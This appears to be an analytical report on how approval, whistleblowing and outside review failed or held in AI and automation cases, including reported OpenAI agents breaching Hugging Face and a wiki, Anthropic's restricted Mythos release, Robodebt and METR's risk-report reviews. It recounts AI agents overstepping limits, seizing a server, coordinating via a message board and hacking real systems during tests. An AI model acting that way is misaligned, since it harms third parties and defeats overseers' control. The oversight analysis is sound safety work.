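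The timing of approval also mattered. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), says OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. He argues that each new ability an agent acquires should prompt a fresh decision on whether to continue. A rule covering only public release would have missed the problem, because the model most responsible for the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

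The two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring did so in emails that The New York Times saw, according to its article, republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no extra controls followed, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article. Staff also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, but the employees' complaint was about what happened after their warnings had reached executives.

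In June, the test went on because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI's monitors now alert security and research staff, who can end an experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This rule could still weaken with use, because responders who see hundreds of harmless alerts may start dismissing alerts as false alarms as readily as Claude Code's users approve prompts.

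### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment, and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

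This is good evidence about the agents, but not about the people supervising them. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it. The dates on which staff noticed something and let the tests continue therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had reason to present itself well, though it did publish several embarrassing facts about itself.

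Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models. Such work also depends on staff who feel free to help, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni recount in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI later dismissed METR's technical contact.

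The dispute over a second incident shows why voluntary accounts may be incomplete. Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' claim was about executives. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Blumenthal (2026) complained to Sam Altman that the agents' campaign was more extensive than OpenAI had disclosed.

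Critics can get the record wrong as well. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists some 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages under 27 June. Wijk and colleagues' count of those messages covers 8 to 13 July, after the restart. Moving them to June makes the on-call staff look far more careless than the evidence supports.

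Nguyen and colleagues are more convincing in their main argument, that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from the managers who set the rules and resumed the tests. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Alabama has already sent OpenAI a subpoena. Unlike an invited evaluator, an official with a subpoena can demand the emails and logs that would show who approved the restart.

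### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because its hacking ability had improved sharply. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

The people deciding had relevant test results and could say no. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber offence, and no law required outside approval, so the company's leaders probably chose to impose the restriction. Different leaders, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could have decided otherwise.

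Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic's judgement. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model improved the ability to find flaws in practice. A public release would therefore have most helped attackers who knew of a flaw but didn't know how to exploit it.

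Anthropic also had something to gain from restraint. Saying publicly that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its capabilities, and the selected organisations are the kind of customers an AI company wants. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do if caution brought no benefits, though this does not make the decision wrong.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction thus gave defenders a head start of about two months and Anthropic time to add a condition to its approval. It is hard to say whether two months was enough. Defenders might have had about seven months before similar abilities became common if other developers had kept to the trend and Anthropic had held back the whole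 class of models for that long.

Restricting a model's release also does not reduce the risks of testing it beforehand. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

### Robodebt

Robodebt shows the same problems in a much simpler system. The Australian government began the scheme in 2015 to recover suspected welfare overpayments. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If nobody supplied payslips, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

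Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The worker truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system would count A$1,000 as unreported income for each fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt.

Under social security law, a person's entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, so average earnings could not prove that someone owed money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The commission considered 1,092 submissions and heard 115 witnesses, according to Information Age. It could examine internal documents and question officials in public, so its findings are much stronger evidence about who knew what than a company's account of itself.

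All three safeguards could have changed the outcome:

- Approval. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the following year mentioned neither averaging nor any need to change the law, the commission found. Cabinet could have refused it or asked parliament for new powers, but ministers who relied on the document had no reason to do either.
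- Trained staff. Compliance officers had previously checked people's records and could contact employers before raising a debt. The new system left most of this work to the people who received the letters. The commission found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports.
- Reporting. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly. The scheme continued.

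By the end of 2016, the department running Australia's Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. An officer who questioned one debt could correct that case, but thousands more notices would go out the next day. To stop them, someone senior had to act on the legal problem. The government did not concede in court until November 2019 that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

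A later inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell's breaches included failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture that prevented staff from properly raising problems, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. These two failures reinforced each other, because managers who had no legal advice could dismiss a warning as a complaint about policy, and they felt less need for advice when staff raised no warnings.

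A course on automation bias would not have fixed this, because some officials already knew about the legal problem. Training the remaining officers to spot a false debt would have helped more, but only if they also had the authority to cancel it. One of the commission's 57 recommendations was for a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would let people raise warnings outside the department that wanted the savings.

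### Bypassed, uninformed or effective

| Decision | Who had to approve | What they knew | Could they refuse? | Approval was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | Joint safety board | Nothing in advance, by Kokotajlo's account | Only if Microsoft waited | Bypassed |
| OpenAI's tests, 27 June | Unclear; on-call staff advised | Agents were communicating and moving through the network | Unclear | Uninformed about the danger |
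| OpenAI's restart, 7 July | Unclear | Agents had taken over a server; leaders missed the significance of their communication | Presumably | Uninformed, possibly absent |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's leaders | Results of hacking tests | Yes | Effective for general release |
| Robodebt | Cabinet | A proposal that left out the legal problem | Yes | Uninformed |

A second signature would have done little to prevent Robodebt, because another minister reading the same proposal would have missed the same fact. Cabinet needed to see the lawyers' actual advice. More information would not have helped the joint safety board unless Microsoft also had to wait for the board's decision. At OpenAI, a named person with the power to refuse the restart would have needed to hear from the responders who had found the message board.

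The only decision in the table that held was also the only one made by people who understood the danger, had the power to refuse and used it. One case is too few to establish that those conditions are enough. Successful refusals are also easy to miss, because a company that cancels a dangerous test seldom has an incident to report.

### Judging a decision after the harm

OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were, so one would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless to judge the on-call staff fairly.

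Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000 and would always prevent a breach. If one in 200 such alerts leads to a serious breach, a pause is worthwhile when the breach would cost more than $10 million. If only one in 5,000 does, the threshold rises to $250 million. These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI has not published the real ones, but they show how a reasonable person might have let the test continue on 27 June.

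The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then agents had taken administrator control of a server, which is far rarer and more alarming than unusual network traffic, and waiting a few more days would have done little harm compared with a breach of another company. Hindsight is even less of a concern in judging Robodebt, because lawyers had identified the central problem before the scheme began.

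Hindsight affects judgments of the Mythos decision differently, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. If few attacks occurred that spring, the restriction might have prevented more, or few people might have attempted them even with access.

Approvers can make later judgements of their decisions fairer by writing down beforehand what they know, what worries them and what would make them stop. If OpenAI had done this on 7 July, investigators could compare its reasons for restarting with what the responders already knew, instead of reconstructing those reasons from a report written after the breach.

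## Outside reviews of the boards, teams and regulators behind the safeguards

A written record of why a company restarted a test helps only if someone with the expertise and authority to object reads it. Whistleblowing and training also depend on people, and published policies rarely describe how independent, expert or well funded those people are. In 2026 outsiders examined several of the groups responsible for these safeguards, including OpenAI's safety teams, Anthropic's risk assessors and the California agencies that administer SB 53.

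### What has to stand behind each safeguard

A whistleblower's report should go to someone who does not answer to the person accused, and be investigated by someone who can interpret a model's test results. Independence achieves little without that skill, since an independent lawyer might close the waterworks case because the transcript looks harmless.

Training needs a budget, because a team without one will drop the course when a launch is late. It also needs a standard for judging whether the people who finished it can do the job. Approvers need to be able to refuse without losing pay, promotion or their post. Somebody else has to check that these conditions are met.

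### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly divide these roles using a model called the three lines of defence:

- Operating teams take the risks and manage them from day to day.
- Risk and compliance staff set limits and challenge the operating teams.
- Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to executives.

At a frontier developer, the operating teams would build and test the model, and risk staff would decide whether the waterworks result crossed a threshold in the safety framework. Auditors might later pick ten past releases and check whether every alarming result had reached the safety committee. Few developers describe this auditing role in their safety frameworks.

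The board oversees all three groups. It appoints the chief executive, decides how much risk the company may take and, ideally, controls the pay and dismissal of the head of audit, so that executives can't punish that person for an unwelcome finding. A committee of non-executive directors is better placed to do this than a board that includes the chief executive.

As with two approvers, the three checks are weaker when they rely on the same information. If each group would miss 20% of dangerous results and their errors were independent, all three would miss the same result less than 1% of the time. But if risk staff and auditors only read the operating team's test report, they would miss any danger the team missed, and the combined miss rate would stay at 20%.

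Critics usually object that the model adds paperwork without giving the staff who do the checking any power. British banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the system had given the banks a false sense of security, partly because risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

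Boards can lack power too. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors had the legal authority to overrule the chief executive, but lacked the information and support to make their decision last.

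To tell whether a company has this problem, reviewers need more than its organisation chart. It would be more useful to know how often risk staff delayed a launch, how long executives left audit findings unfixed, and what happened to the careers of people who said no.

### OpenAI's reorganised safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly changed where its safety staff sit, as TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) recounts.

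| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged safety and research under one leader, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left |

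Under the July change, safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less leverage to delay a product.

In terms of the three lines model, OpenAI moved its risk staff closer to its operating teams. Risk staff who sit beside the engineers will hear about a strange result sooner, perhaps while it is still easy to fix. But if they want to stop a release, they now have to persuade a leader who is also responsible for research progress.

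In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for subjects such as biology and hacking. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for having repeated the story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

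The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, separate leaders handle separate risks, but the accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. That matters less than whether anyone assesses the risks together. For example, a model might fall just short of the danger thresholds for hacking and for self-improvement, yet still be dangerous because it combines the two.

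TNW gives a reasonable argument for dividing the work, which is that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. It also reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, so the company could still act on an alarming result after the changes. But OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, and it had unusually strong reasons to be careful that month because it was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach.

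### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, with different degrees of access.

| Review | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report did not establish this |
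| October, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November, on automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive other internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answers were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". For example, if 20 people all say a model cannot do their job, as many as 14% of their colleagues might still disagree (at the 95% confidence level). With 200 people, the figure falls to about 1.5%.

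METR would probably have rejected the risk report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A board that relied on the report would therefore have reached the right answer on inadequate grounds, and might also rely on inadequate evidence when judging a more dangerous model.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably contain any harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models'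 limits rather than to safeguards or training, so the reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own document, so they could find flaws in its argument but couldn't check it against the underlying logs. The internal version they read included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which isn't an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

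METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR's disagreement about the early warning threshold matters for authorisation, because a company that judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold also decides when its stricter rules begin.

Readers can check very little of this. METR discloses in the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

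This much secrecy is avoidable. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

### Access without authority

Since October, six METR staff have worked inside Anthropic with company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. This encouragement gives employees some of the protection that OpenAI's dismissed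 researchers say they lacked.

Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded team publishes. It can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. The terms of METR's November assessment were broader and let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

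*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

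METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners home or edit their findings, and the examiners' agency can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

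More authority would not solve every problem. Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor compares standard accounts with settled rules, but AI companies make no standard claims about the risk of loss of control, and there is no settled way to measure it. A model may score well on a behavioural test only because training taught it to pass. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

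### What California's agencies can receive, understand and act on

SB 53 gives part of the checking to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to avoid both fixing bad rules in place by acting too early and leaving the public exposed by waiting. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to verify that evidence.

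Companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, as Brookings explains, while covered employees can report dangers to the Attorney General. From January 2027, each agency must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it has received, combined into totals, according to ZwillGen. With reports split this way, one office could hold a company's bland account of an event while the other holds an employee's alarming account of it. The public may also learn little from the summaries, because so few companies are covered that officials will have to leave out almost anything specific.

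Information about some dangers, such as the waterworks finding, may not reach either office. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, must also understand the reports and decide which AI incidents need immediate attention. Ziosi and colleagues list this sorting among the early choices that will shape the system for years. They also want California to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models. The pool of experts is small, as the job moves of people who worked on the Carnegie report show. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

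The agencies' power to act is even weaker. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If that is right, employees do much of the verification that the law assigns to the state, although SB 53 protects only some of them.

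On 18 November the state published recommendations that would change this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, where an AI model designs its successor without human input. Newsom's term ends in January, so others will have to turn these proposals into law. Using the shutdown power would also require someone who can recognise an emergency within hours.

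### Expertise in public bodies

Regulators elsewhere face the same shortage. In 2025 the European Commission put the EU AI Office's staff at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators. The UK's AI Security Institute said around the same time that it had more than 100 technical staff, which makes it unusually strong, but it cannot block a model's release. Headcount is also a crude measure, because a small office whose staff have trained large models may understand a whistleblower's test result better than a much larger one without that experience.

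Technical skill does not prevent mistakes either. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported tests in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. Its tests needed an authorisation rule as much as OpenAI's did, and a law that requires more outside testing will need rules for the testers.

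News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, but that lawmakers are only beginning to understand evaluators' work and its pitfalls. EconoTimes summarises one pitfall raised by Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face. Testing only a model may miss what it can do with better software around it, and a weaker model with good software can outperform a stronger one. A law that requires an audit of "the model" could therefore miss the system that people use.

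### Dissent channels in a secret government project

Every outside route for raising concerns becomes harder to use if the government builds the most capable AI itself. Staff on a classified project could not go to the press, an ordinary regulator or a group such as METR without risking prosecution. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what could replace those routes if the United States took direct control of developing human-level AI.

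The main proposal is a dissent channel, a formal way for staff to disagree with a decision. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already have them. Some only make sure that leaders hear the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the nuclear regulator's kind, which has to resolve it:

1. An employee submits a technical objection, for example about a reactor's safety.
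2. A panel of three reviews it. Ideally they know the subject and sit outside the employee's chain of command.
3. A surrogate can argue the case, so that the employee stays anonymous.
4. The employee can appeal against the result.

In an AI project, internal auditors could serve on the panel. This would go further than OpenAI's published process for safety concerns, which does not include a review of the decision itself. But even a fair panel would still be part of the project.

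Legal protection for whistleblowers is uncertain. The government's Office of Special Counsel has said it is "untested" whether whistleblower law protects people who use dissent channels. Contractors are allowed to report a substantial and specific danger, but experts disagree so widely about AI risk that such a danger may be hard to prove. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

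To speed up warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system might have carried news of the agents' message board from OpenAI's responders to the leaders who never grasped its significance.

The proposal would also reverse the usual authorisation rule by letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run. Continuing the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, perhaps within an hour at first. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether to resume. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. Someone who wants the project to fail could use this power for sabotage, but the need for early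 approval limits how long one person could hold up the work. A false alarm would waste about an hour of computing time, a small loss compared with the harm an escaped model could do.

### Ombudsperson, regulator or independent body

Outside a classified project, a worried employee could in principle turn to three kinds of recipient. One is a company ombudsperson, whom the employer appoints to hear concerns in confidence, outside the normal chain of command.

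| | Company ombudsperson | Regulator's office | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by | The company | The public | Donors, fees or a public grant |
| Knowledge of the model | Can ask colleagues the same day | Depends on its staff and on what companies must disclose | Depends on the access companies allow |
| Power over a release | None, but can reach those who have it | Varies; the European Commission can order a withdrawal | None |
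| Legal protection for the reporter | Uncertain | Usually the strongest | Usually none |

An ombudsperson can help when executives have not noticed a problem and would fix it if they knew, but offers little when they already know, as OpenAI's leaders apparently did about weak monitoring. The role can also mislead staff into thinking their reports are legally protected. SB 53 protects an internal report to a colleague only if that colleague can investigate or correct the problem. Ombudspersons traditionally advise and mediate without investigating, so reports to them may not qualify. A company can reduce this doubt by giving its ombudsperson power to investigate, direct access to the board's independent directors and a fixed term that executives can't cut short.

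A regulator is the better choice when the company's leaders are the problem. But its independence helps much less if no one there can interpret a transcript, and AIWI's survey suggests that insiders expect regulators to lack that ability.

An independent body could supply the missing expertise. The closest precedent is NASA's handling of pilots' reports. An equivalent body for AI would need a legal right to receive confidential information, and anyone who shares it would need legal protection. Without these legal provisions, an employee who takes a safety concern to METR relies on the employer's goodwill.

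With a week left before the release, a member of the developer's staff who had found the waterworks result could tell both an ombudsperson and a regulator on the same day, because California, unlike New York, does not generally expect employees to warn their employer first. The ombudsperson would have the better chance of delaying the release, and the regulator would have a dated record if the company went ahead.
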